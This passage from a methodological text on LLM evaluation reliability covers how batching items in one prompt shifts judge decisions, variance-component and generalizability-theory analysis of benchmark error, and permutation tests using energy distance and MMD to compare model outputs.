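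None of this is possible on a hosted service, and Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the random seed there usually doesn't remove batch effects. The auditor can still interleave the conditions, so that rounding adds to the noise floor without biasing the comparison. If the service returns token probabilities, the auditor can also count near-ties to estimate how easily rounding could change the answers. Fu and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to many reruns.

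### Several items in one prompt

Teams often ask a model to grade many items in one prompt because they then pay for the instructions only once. The model reads all the items before it writes its first verdict, and it has its earlier verdicts in context when it writes each later one. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested how much this affects the grades. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded 2,000 items on each of three tasks: the harm in social-media comments, the correctness of short science answers, and the star ratings of written reviews. Each prompt held 25 items, and the researchers randomly divided the same 2,000 items into batches three times. They reduced each grade to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an answer was fully correct.

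In one case, Qwen3 (4B) marked a student's correct answer as correct when grading it alone, partially correct in two random batches, and correct in a third.

For comparison, the researchers renamed the item labels, reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time instead of in a compute batch. The last change, which affects only rounding, altered 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions on harm and grading. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed with a new random partition and, after the slash, with whichever of the three baseline changes had the largest effect.

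| Model | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4B) | 13.3 / 4.6 | 12.9 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 2.2 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 15.5 / 6.2 | 11.7 / 4.6 | 3.6 / 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 13.0 / 4.4 | 10.7 / 4.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Granite 3.3 (8B) | 15.7 / 5.9 | 21.7 / 8.4 | 3.5 / 2.1 |
| GLM-4 (9B) | 16.2 / 6.5 | 15.6 / 8.0 | 2.9 / 1.3 |

On the harm and grading tasks, a new partition changed 11% to 22% of decisions, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than the largest baseline. The effect appeared on grading even though the models were told in the prompt that each answer was graded on its own.

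Batching hardly changed the models' ability to rank items. This ability is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC changed by −0.033 to +0.010 between single-item and batched grading. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, it may not reflect changes in how many items a model flags. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and only 31% in batches, but its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835.

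Smaller batches reduced the dependence only a little. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions on harm and grading differed from the decision made when the item was judged alone, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty.

Xie and Alanwar also edited the models' outputs partway through to see how the neighbours affect a verdict. When they replaced only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, 7% to 23% of decisions on harm and grading changed. Replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%. Hiding the earlier verdicts would therefore not make the decisions independent.

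### Order, slot and membership

A new partition changes three things for an item: its slot (its position in the prompt), its membership (the set of items that share the prompt), and the order in which those neighbours appear. Xie and Alanwar separated the effects of these by redrawing some and keeping the rest fixed.

Suppose an item gets a positive decision in a share p of all possible batches. Two independent batches then give different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of the decision. Half the flip rate is therefore a variance, and the researchers could divide it into parts. These are the results for Qwen3 (8B) on harm, averaged over the partitions:

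| Change to the batch | Order | Slot | Membership | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the slot, reorder the others | new | same | same | 9.3% |
| Reorder the whole batch | new | new | same | 12.8% |
| Keep the slot, new neighbours | new | same | new | 13.0% |
| New random partition | new | new | new | 14.9% |

Reordering the whole batch varies everything except membership. The flips it lacks, compared with a new partition, measure how much membership contributes on average over all slots and orders. The same reasoning gives the contribution of the slot:

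membership = 14.9 − 12.8 = 2.1 points

slot = 14.9 − 13.0 = 1.9 points

order = 9.3 points

interaction of slot and membership = 14.9 − 2.1 − 1.9 − 9.3 = 1.6 points

Order accounts for about 62% of the flips here. The 9.3 points attributed to order also include its interactions with the other two factors and any rounding noise. That figure is probably slightly low, because the researchers measured this row at five fixed slots, including the first, where verdicts were much more stable. A random partition puts only one item in 25 in the first slot. With the slots weighted correctly, order accounted for 62% to 80% of the flips across the ten combinations of model and task, and membership for 0% to 14%.

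The evidence for a membership effect is less clear than the evidence for the total effect. Before the runs, the researchers chose a measure that gave the first slot too much weight and so overstated the membership effect. They report that, with corrected weights, the result is borderline by their criterion. A follow-up in which the models graded every batch in nine orders gave a more precise estimate, and the effect was distinguishable from zero in all ten combinations.

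### Why small effects flip many decisions

A disturbance can change many decisions while leaving AUROC almost constant. Suppose the model gives each item a hidden score and makes a positive decision when the score exceeds a threshold. Let the scores be normally distributed with a variance of 1, and let D be the share of that variance that comes from the batch. The difference between an item's scores in two independent batches then has a standard deviation of √(2D).

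A decision flips only if the threshold falls between the item's two scores, so the item has to be about that close to the threshold. When D is small, the number of items within a given distance of the threshold is proportional to the distance. The flip rate is therefore proportional to √D. With the threshold at the median, the exact formula is

flip rate = arccos(1 − D)/π

If the batch contributes 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions flip, and if it contributes 10%, 14.4% flip. To cut the flips to a tenth, a team would have to cut the batch's share of the variance to about a hundredth of its current size.

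The loss in AUROC is proportional to D. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width and the batch contributes 10% of the variance within each class, the batch effect lowers an AUROC of 0.81 only to 0.80. Few validation studies would treat a loss that small as a problem.

The effect on decisions also depends on how many items are near the threshold. Models' star ratings agreed closely with the true ratings (AUROC 0.96). A new partition changed 16% to 21% of the written ratings but only 2.9% to 3.9% of the decisions, because most changes, such as from five stars to four, stayed on the same side of the threshold.

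### Limits of voting

One proposed remedy is to grade each batch in several random orders and take the majority verdict for each item. Xie and Alanwar tried this on harm and grading tasks, then counted the decisions that still differed between two partitions.

| Orders per batch | Share of the original flips that remained |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

Voting over orders leaves more than half of the flips for two reasons. First, reordering a batch never changes which items are in it, so the membership effect remains however many orders the team uses. Second, even without a membership effect, the square-root law means that averaging nine scores would cut the variance to a ninth but the flips only to about a third, and by the researchers' model a majority vote would still leave 42% to 45% of them. The vote does worse than averaging because it discards how far each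 score was from the threshold.

Voting over independent random batches averages out the effect of which items are graded together, but it gives the typical batched decision, which can differ from the single-item one. After fifteen batches, the majority still disagreed with single-item grading on 8.4% to 17.8% of items, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for one batch. This disagreement doesn't show which decision is better.

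These results come from open models using greedy decoding on English text, with one prompt template and a reworded variant. Larger models changed fewer decisions, but in four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new partition still changed 6% to 15% of decisions on harm and grading, 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points more than the largest baseline. Large commercial models could be more or less sensitive.

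### Stable accuracy with unstable decisions

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about batching. They had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets on four questions, such as whether a tweet was relevant to content moderation, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. For six of the models, labelling 100 tweets per prompt kept accuracy within 2 points of labelling one at a time, at less than a fifth of the token cost. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, lost 27 to 36 points at the largest batch sizes, partly because many of their replies were unreadable.

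Both studies can be right because equal accuracy doesn't require equal decisions. For a yes-or-no decision, let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates under two partitions and e₁₂ the share of items that are wrong under both. Then

flip rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

If a model gets 20% of items wrong under each partition and 13% wrong under both, its accuracy is 80% each time, but 14% of decisions flip. With these error rates, the flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

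Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order throughout, so they didn't measure flips between random partitions. They argue that the error from batching is smaller than the disagreement between human coders, which was 6% to 21%. But their figure for batching is a net change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel, while disagreement between coders counts every item on which they differ. The flip rate would be the fairer comparison, and Xie and Alanwar found flip rates of 11% to 22% on harm and grading, which are no smaller than the human disagreement. The commercial models may flip less often, but the accuracy figures don't show whether they do.

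One of Pipal and colleagues' own results suggests that neighbouring tweets did affect the labels. Several models identified a tweet's topic more accurately in larger batches. The researchers suggest that seeing other tweets helped the models judge the boundaries between categories. That effect would be useful, but a tweet's label would still depend on the tweets around it.

Whether batching is acceptable depends on the use. A researcher who needs only the overall share of relevant tweets may be able to tolerate many flips that cancel out, while a student whose grade depends on the other answers in the prompt has a reason to object. Xie and Alanwar recommend putting ambiguous items in separate prompts and caching the shared instructions to limit the cost. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, each item takes 50, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens.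 Ignoring the output and the cost of creating the cache, the input cost per item is equivalent to

- 1,050 tokens for one item per prompt without a cache;
- 1,000/25 + 50 = 90 tokens for batches of 25 without a cache;
- 0.1 × 1,000 + 50 = 150 tokens for one item per prompt with a cache.

Caching saves most of what batching saves and keeps other items out of the prompt, although it can still change the rounding.

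A team that does use prompt batches to compare two models should not grade each model's answers in separate batches. The weaker model's answers would all be graded alongside other weak answers, so the effect of the batch on the grades could not be separated from the effect of the model. Assigning both models' answers to batches at random removes this confounding. Repeating the grading with several new partitions shows how much of the gap between the models depends on which answers shared a prompt.

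## Dividing the variance among its sources

A reported score mixes the effects of the questions, the format, the date, the batch and chance. A variance-component model splits the variance of the scores into one part for each source. An auditor can use it to estimate how far the score might move if another team made its own reasonable choices, and which extra model calls would make the score more precise. Testing the factors one at a time doesn't provide these estimates.

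### Questions and repeated runs

The simplest model has a single factor, the item:

score = mean + item + noise

The item term is how much easier or harder a question is than average, and the noise is whatever changes when the same question runs again. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, fitted this model to 16 language models that attempted 99 recent programming problems five times each. With N problems and R runs of each,

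variance of the average score = (V_item + V_noise/R)/N

Rerunning a test reduces only the noise between runs. For the median model, infinitely many runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%, because the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The study used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably produce more noise that reruns could reduce.

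### Crossing questions with formats

Adding format as a second factor, with every question run in every format, gives

score = mean + item + format + item×format + noise

The format term is the effect shared by all questions, such as a layout that lowers accuracy by 2 points on every question. The interaction covers effects that differ between questions. If the four effects are independent, the variance of a single score is the sum of their variances.

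To estimate the components, the auditor calculates a mean square for each source. With I items, F formats and R runs in each cell, the formulas are:

| Source | Mean square (MS) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Item | F × R × variance of the item averages | V_noise + R·V_item×format + F·R·V_item |
| Format | I × R × variance of the format averages | V_noise + R·V_item×format + I·R·V_format |
| Item×format | R × Σ(cell − item − format + overall average)² / ((I − 1)(F − 1)) | V_noise + R·V_item×format |
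| Noise | average variance of the runs within a cell | V_noise |

The format averages differ a little even when format has no effect, because each average includes some noise and some question-specific quirks. Subtracting the interaction's mean square removes that part:

V_format = (MS_format − MS_item×format)/(I × R)

V_item = (MS_item − MS_item×format)/(F × R)

V_item×format = (MS_item×format − MS_noise)/R

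Suppose a pilot with 1,000 questions, five formats and two runs per cell gives mean squares of 1.57 for items, 0.87 for formats, 0.07 for the interaction and 0.03 for noise. Setting each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solving for the variance components gives 0.15 for items, 0.0004 for formats, 0.02 for the interaction and 0.03 for noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, calls this the method of moments and derives the version with one run per cell.

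With one run per cell, the table loses its last row, because a single score has no variance. The interaction's mean square then estimates V_item×format + V_noise, which is 0.05 here, and the two can't be separated. If a model fails a question in only one format, the format may have caused the failure, or the model may have sampled an unlucky token. A team that plans to use one run per cell again doesn't need to separate them, because the error formula divides both by the same number. The distinction matters when the team is deciding whether to rerun the same cells, since reruns reduce the noise but not the interaction.

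Each rerun also has to be a new response from the model. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) planned three runs of every judgment, but the service relaying the requests returned stored replies. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical, and the noise appeared to be zero. Anand found the problem through the response identifiers in the logs.

Reruns with one fixed wording can't reveal the variance between wordings. In a pilot described in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge gave the same 20 responses the same scores twice. The reliability coefficient was therefore 1.000, and would have been however bad the judge was. The main study used three wordings of the scoring instruction to avoid this problem. In simulations, this design recovered the variance between wordings even when the judge had no noise under a fixed wording.

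The mean-square formulas require the same number of runs in every cell, so when some requests fail, analysts usually switch to restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable, but it tends to underestimate them because it treats estimated averages as exact. With five format averages, for example, it in effect divides the sum of squared deviations by 5 instead of 4. REML corrects this by using only combinations of scores in which the overall mean and any other fixed effects cancel out. In a balanced design, it matches the mean-square estimates unless one of them is negative. With only one run per cell, REML can't separate the interaction from the noise, because the data don't contain that information.

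### Projecting the error of a new design

Once the auditor has the components, a formula gives the error of designs that nobody has run yet. For n questions, f formats and r runs per cell,

error variance = V_item/n + V_format/f + V_item×format/(n·f) + V_noise/(n·f·r)

The standard error is its square root. These are the results for the pilot's components:

| Design | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
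| 1,000 questions in one format | 1,000 | 0.0245 |
| The same, run five times | 5,000 | 0.0240 |
| 5,000 questions in one format | 5,000 | 0.0210 |
| 1,000 questions, each in five formats | 5,000 | 0.0155 |
| 1,000 questions, 200 in each of five formats | 1,000 | 0.0167 |

The usual formula for the standard error, the square root of the marks' variance divided by the number of questions, ignores the format and gives 0.0141 for the first design. The true standard error is much larger because all 1,000 questions share the same format effect, which has a standard deviation of √0.0004 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. With one format, the standard error can't fall below 0.02 however many questions the team adds.

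The last design needs no more compute than the first and cuts the error by about a third. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to judges, assigning them to answers in rotation. They compared leaderboards of five models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, using five judge calls per question. When a single randomly chosen judge did all the scoring, the top model differed from the full panel's in 51% of trials. Rotating the judges reduced this to 20%. A team that rotates formats to compare two models should give both models the same format on each question, or differences between formats will add to the noise.

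This way of planning comes from generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests in a 1972 book. In that theory, the pilot is a generalizability study and the projection is a decision study.

### Random factors, fixed factors and two kinds of accuracy

Whether a component belongs in the error depends on what the score is supposed to describe. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the institute's publication AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. In the first case the questions are a fixed factor and in the second they are random. The same choice applies to formats. With 1,000 questions, one format and one run, the pilot's components give four standard errors:

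| | This format only | Formats like this one |
|---|---|---|
| These questions only | 0.0055 | 0.0212 |
| Questions like these | 0.0141 | 0.0245 |

0.0141 is a correct standard error for a team that will always use this template, but it is far too small for a claim about the model in general.

Zhou and colleagues found that treating a model's 99 × 5 = 495 results as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems in the benchmark. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard.

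AI 800-3 estimates generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which expresses the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of fixed and random effects. NIST applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks, where it gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. It also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. They answered each table question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. Rerunning the same questions would therefore add more precision on the logic task, while adding new questions would add more on the table task.

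Judges can be fixed or random too. Zhu and colleagues define the correct score as the average over their own panel of five, so the judges' contribution to the error with K judges is

(V_judge/K) × (5 − K)/(5 − 1)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench, V_judge was 0.427. Using one judge therefore adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.65 points on a ten-point scale, and using all five adds none. To estimate what five other judges would have said, a reader has to treat these five as a random sample, which leaves an error of about 0.33 points.

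### Total evaluation error

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) extends the crossed model to all the main choices in an evaluation and calls the result total evaluation error. Each score is the sum of a mean, the effects of the item, prompt wording, temperature and model, five two-way interactions, and noise. Messing treats items and prompts as random, because another team could have drawn different ones, and temperature and model as fixed. In grading, an item is a question together with its answer, and the "model" is the judge.

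The model assumes that reruns and prompt variants are exchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes them in advance. It also assumes that effects add up with no important interactions among three or more factors, and that the random effects are independent and normally distributed. In simulations that broke these assumptions in five ways, the projected errors stayed within 9% of the truth on average. For one model at one temperature, with N items, P prompts and R runs, the projection is

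error variance = (V_item + V_item×temperature)/N + (V_prompt + V_prompt×temperature)/P + V_item×prompt/(N·P) + V_noise/(N·P·R)

Messing's safety data come from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. Three judges classified 141 answers as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the instruction and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination, for 50,760 calls in total. The interaction between answer and judge contributed about 44% of the variance, and wording contributed less than 5%. The judges roughly agreed on how many answers were safe but not on which ones. Messing projects that three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. The full design would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 3%.

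In the MMLU data, where an answer key replaces the judge, the three terms involving the prompt together contributed 2.7%. This may seem hard to square with the gaps of tens of points that other studies have found between formats. The pilot's components show that a small share of the variance and a large spread can describe the same data:

- Format contributes 0.0004 of the total variance of 0.2004 in a single score, or 0.2%.
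- The expected gap between the best and worst of ten formats is about 6 points, close to the median of 7.5 points that Sclar and colleagues found.
- The brittleness score of Romanou and colleagues, which includes the interaction and the noise, would be 0.0504/0.2004, or 25%.
- Format accounts for 0.0004/0.0006, or two-thirds, of the variance of an average over 1,000 questions in one format.

A factor that all items share may account for little of the variance of a single score but most of the variance of the average, because averaging over more items doesn't reduce its effect. In Zhu and colleagues' data for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench, differences between judges made up 26% of the variance of a single score but more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark average under one judge.

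Messing's percentages seem to describe the variance of the average over the whole design. Using one judge instead of three would triple every term that averages over judges, and Messing projects that the total variance would rise by 106%. Those terms must therefore make up 53% of the variance of the average, and the remaining 47% is enough to include the reported 44%. If this reading is right, averaging over five wordings had already cut the contribution of wording to a fifth of what it would be in a single-prompt evaluation.

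Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Messing's prompt variants as rewordings of one instruction, so they probably resemble each other more than prompts from different teams would. Messing therefore calls the estimate of prompt variance a lower bound. The largest gaps elsewhere came from changing the layout or separator, taking the worst of many formats, and using scoring rules that sometimes misread the answer. The safety result is good evidence that rewording an instruction matters less than changing the judge on this task, but it provides little evidence about layout.

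Ignoring these sources makes intervals too narrow. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 80% of the time in the safety data and 49% of the time when judges rated political ideology on a scale. Including the additional components raised this to 93% in both cases.

### Models, prompts and runs on a creative task

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured a much larger effect of prompts. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each combination. An automated system rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response. They then used REML to divide the variance (the interaction share for the number of ideas is what remains after the other three):

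| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model×prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Run | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The variance in the number of ideas is eight times as large between runs as between prompts, so comparing two prompts with one response each would mostly measure random variation between runs.

The 36.4% isn't an estimate of sensitivity to format, because only four of the ten prompts made minor changes such as spelling errors or a new order of information. Five used different strategies, such as asking the model to adopt a creative persona, which should change the answers. The study also used a single object, so there was no item variance to reduce the prompt's share, as there is on a benchmark with questions of varying difficulty.

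Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompt's share of the variance in originality. They resampled the runs within each combination of model and prompt, so the interval applies only to these ten prompts and twelve models. If the ten prompts' effects were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true prompt variance would run from about half the estimate to 3.3 times the estimate.

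### Comparing two models

An effect that two models share doesn't change the comparison between them. If a format lowers both scores by 2 points, the gap stays the same. The model×format interaction does affect the comparison, and it doesn't shrink as the team adds questions. If its variance is 0.0002 for each model, a lead measured in one format has a standard error of at least √(2 × 0.0002) = 0.02, or 2 points.

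Anand measured the same kind of interaction for judges, with 42 systems (14 models under three prompt configurations) and nine judges scoring answers from 0 to 5. The smallest difference that a comparison can detect reliably is about

1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

With 30 MT-Bench questions and one judge, this limit was 0.63 points. Anand collected 60 improvements from published papers, and their median was 0.28 points. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately, the interaction between system and judge became very small, so the limit depends on the scoring method as well as the judges.

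Generalizability theory distinguishes relative reliability, which concerns rankings, from absolute reliability, which also concerns the level of the scores. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had models from seven providers score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from the transcripts, 33.4% from constant differences between providers, and 32.2% from the remainder, which combines interaction and noise. A strict provider lowers every score but leaves the ranking alone. Treating the average shares as one measure, a mean over seven providers has

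relative reliability = 34.4/(34.4 + 32.2/7) = 0.88

absolute reliability = 34.4/(34.4 + (33.4 + 32.2)/7) = 0.79

In the actual data, ten of the 13 measures reached 0.80 for rankings (relative reliability), but only five did so for levels (absolute reliability). Relative reliability is enough for a leaderboard, but a rule such as "deploy if the model scores above 80%" requires absolute reliability, so the constant effect of a format or judge counts fully as error.

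### Dates and evaluation batches

The date in the prompt and the evaluation batch enter the model as two more factors:

score = mean + item + format + date + batch + interactions + noise

An evaluation run once with one date has the full V_date + V_batch in its error variance. If batches differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the five-format design rises from 0.0155 to 0.0184. Reruns within the same batch can't measure the variance between batches. If the template inserts the current date and the team runs one batch a day, date and batch are also confounded. For an open model, the auditor can separate them by running prompts with several different dates in each batch.

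The model also helps to interpret a spread in scores between dates. Random changes in the answers to individual questions belong to the item×date interaction and affect the score less on a longer test. Such changes could explain the gaps that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on GSM8K. A date effect common to all questions would move the score by the same amount on a test of any length. The auditor separates the two by subtracting the interaction's mean square.

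Two or three batches are too few to estimate a batch variance. Suppose the observed standard deviation between batch averages is 1 point, other noise is negligible and batch effects follow a normal distribution. These are the 95% intervals for the true standard deviation:

| Number of batches | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
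| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 |

The estimate can also be misleadingly small by chance. With two batches, it falls below a quarter of the true standard deviation about one time in five. Adding questions to each batch doesn't help, so a team that can run 1,000 questions learns more from ten batches of 100 than from two of 500. Messing reports that 95% intervals based on about three levels of a factor contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time, and recommends a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model to measure how much the estimates vary.

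Another option is a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the analyst states in advance how plausible each value of the batch variance is, then updates this prior with the data to get a posterior distribution. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses this approach with three families of prompts and calculates reliability across the whole posterior, so its intervals include uncertainty about the variance components. With few levels, the answer depends heavily on the prior. For the three batches with an observed standard deviation of 1 point, a half-normal prior with a scale of 2 points changes the 95% interval from 0.5–6.3 points to roughly 0.6–3.5. The interval is narrower because the prior makes larger values unlikely, which is justified only if earlier audits or other knowledge support it.

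### When the assumptions fail

The noise in right-or-wrong marks isn't normally distributed, and its variance changes with the difficulty of the question. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the noise variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and close to 0 when the question is very easy or very hard. The Stanford chapter shows that the mean-square estimators still work on average, because V_noise is then the average of p(1 − p) over the cells. But each source's share of the variance depends on whether results are analyzed as accuracy or log-odds. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 62% but one of 95% only to 97%, so a format effect that is the same for every question in log-odds becomes an item×format interaction in accuracy. In Messing's safety data, where 94% of verdicts were "safe", switching to log-odds raised the item×judge share from 44% to 87%,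 though the components kept roughly the same order of importance.

A single noise figure can also hide large differences between categories. In the same data, the noise variance was 0.001 for answers giving specialized advice and 0.033 for those about sex crimes. The average is adequate for projecting the error of a test with the same mix of questions, but it would be badly wrong for a new test mostly about sex crimes. An auditor should therefore estimate the noise separately for each category before changing the mix.

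Subtracting mean squares can produce a negative variance estimate, even though a true variance can't be negative. With five formats and no real format effect, this happens about 59% of the time. In a pilot with 100 questions, five formats, one run per cell and the components used above, it would happen about 30% of the time, even though the formats differ with a standard deviation of 2 points. Software often reports negative estimates as zero, so a reported zero should come with an interval. An auditor who averages results from several pilots should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros makes the average too high.

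Prompt formats are rarely a random sample. There is no complete list of the templates people might use, and a team usually tests a few that it wrote itself or generated with one program. The three families in *Knowledge without Wisdom* are a plain prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates document retrieval. These are common strategies, but the variance among three chosen strategies is hard to interpret as the variance among prompts in general. A team can make the random-sample assumption more credible by collecting templates from different people or published harnesses and choosing some at random. Otherwise, it can treat the formats as fixed and report the results for each one.

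Even with a good sample, the shares depend on which levels the researcher included. In one of Messing's comparisons, the item×judge share was 23.8% with judges of mixed ability, 28.3% with three open models and 60.6% with three closed frontier models. Anand found that MT-Bench with a single judge and unlimited questions would have a relative reliability of 0.600 if the judge came from the full set of nine, which included a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 if it came from the six current models. Adding harder and easier questions to a benchmark would lower every other factor's share without changing how much any format moves the score. An auditor should report the variance components in squared points and list the levels, so that readers can calculate the shares for the design they plan to use.

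## Comparing whole outputs instead of scores

Comparing scores misses changes in the outputs that don't affect the scores. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared two altered copies of Llama 3.1 (8B), one served by the company Perplexity and one compressed to 4 bits. The copies scored 6% and 0% on HumanEval, so both would look like failures on a leaderboard. But Perplexity's copy wrote incorrect code, while the compressed copy produced nonsense, such as a single word followed by a row of exclamation marks.

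Correct answers can also become longer, ruder or more hesitant without changing the score. If a harness marks refusals as wrong, a model that starts refusing questions it used to get wrong will keep the same score.

To compare the outputs themselves, the auditor first has to decide how to represent them.

| Representation | What it keeps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen features, such as length or refusal | the properties the auditor measures | everything else |
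| Token or character strings | exact wording and order | that two wordings mean the same |
| Embeddings | roughly, topic and meaning | small edits that matter, such as a changed dose |

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". These sentences make the same recommendation, but comparing them word by word gives no matches because no word is in the same position in both.

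One audit can use several representations of the outputs. In *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias* (Yu, Choi and Kim, 2025), models answered the same socially sensitive questions in six languages. When the prompt asked for an unacceptable answer, the researchers recorded only whether the model refused, and compared languages with McNemar's test. Refusal rates differed significantly in 127 of 135 comparisons, each between two languages on one topic. The researchers compared acceptable answers using embeddings. Those differences are harder to interpret because an embedding model may give a text and its faithful translation different positions.

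### Distances within and between conditions

The average distance between two conditions means little without a noise floor, so energy distance compares it with the distances within each condition. Let X and X′ be independent outputs from one condition, and Y and Y′ independent outputs from the other. Then

energy distance = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where E is an average and |X − Y| is the distance between two outputs. If both conditions have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. With ordinary straight-line distance, it is 0 only in that case.

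Suppose the outputs are just numbers, with X = {0, 1} and Y = {3, 4}. The four distances between the conditions are 3, 4, 2 and 3, which average 3. Within X, pairing each point with every point including itself gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.5, and Y gives the same. The energy distance is therefore

2 × 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 5

Leaving out the pairs of a point with itself would give 4. Either convention works if the auditor uses it throughout.

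Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from similarity instead of distance. A kernel k is a function that measures how similar two outputs are, and in the squared form that Gao and colleagues use,

MMD = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)

Replacing the kernel with −|x − y| turns the MMD into the energy distance. A kernel in effect converts each output into a list of features, and the MMD is the squared distance between the two conditions' average features. The choice of kernel therefore determines which changes the auditor can detect. If the only feature is a mark of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, the MMD is the squared difference in accuracy, so it can't detect changes that leave accuracy the same.

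The choice of distance matters in the same way. Auditors often use 1 minus the cosine similarity between embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, the energy distance then reduces to the squared distance between the two average embeddings, so two sets of answers with the same average would look identical even if one set was much more varied. Straight-line distance avoids this problem.

### The permutation test

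An energy distance of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing what chance alone would produce. A permutation test answers this by shuffling the condition labels:

1. Choose the representation, the distance and the number of outputs before looking at any results.
2. Calculate the statistic, such as the energy distance, with the true labels.
3. Shuffle the labels, keeping the number of outputs in each condition the same, and recalculate the statistic.
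4. Repeat step 3 many times, say B = 9,999.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the true one)/(1 + B).

The added 1s count the true labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be 0. With a very small sample, the auditor can list every arrangement instead of shuffling at random. Four numbers can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways:

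| First condition | Second condition | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 3, 4 | 5 |
| 3, 4 | 0, 1 | 5 |
| 0, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| 1, 4 | 0, 3 | 1 |
| 0, 4 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 0, 4 | 1 |

Two of the six reach 5, so p = 1/3. That is the smallest p-value this design can give, even though the two conditions don't overlap. With three outputs per condition the minimum is 0.1, and with four it is 0.029. An auditor with a single prompt therefore needs at least four outputs per condition to get a p-value below 0.05.

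The test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, swapping the labels doesn't change the probability of the data. Interleaving the requests in random order makes this assumption plausible. If all the outputs from one condition came from the same faulty session, they may resemble each other for that reason, and the auditor would have to shuffle whole sessions instead of single outputs.

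The similarities between outputs aren't exchangeable even when the outputs are. With 20 outputs per condition, there are 190 similarities within the first condition and 400 between the two, but one odd output in the first condition affects 39 of them. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar shuffled the similarities in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024). In their 2025 paper, they note that the similarities are correlated and shuffle the raw outputs instead.

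### Shuffling within each prompt

Most audits use many prompts, and answers to different prompts differ for reasons unrelated to the condition being tested. Suppose a second prompt gives outputs of 100 and 101 in the first condition and 103 and 104 in the second. For both prompts, the outputs are higher by 3 in the second condition.

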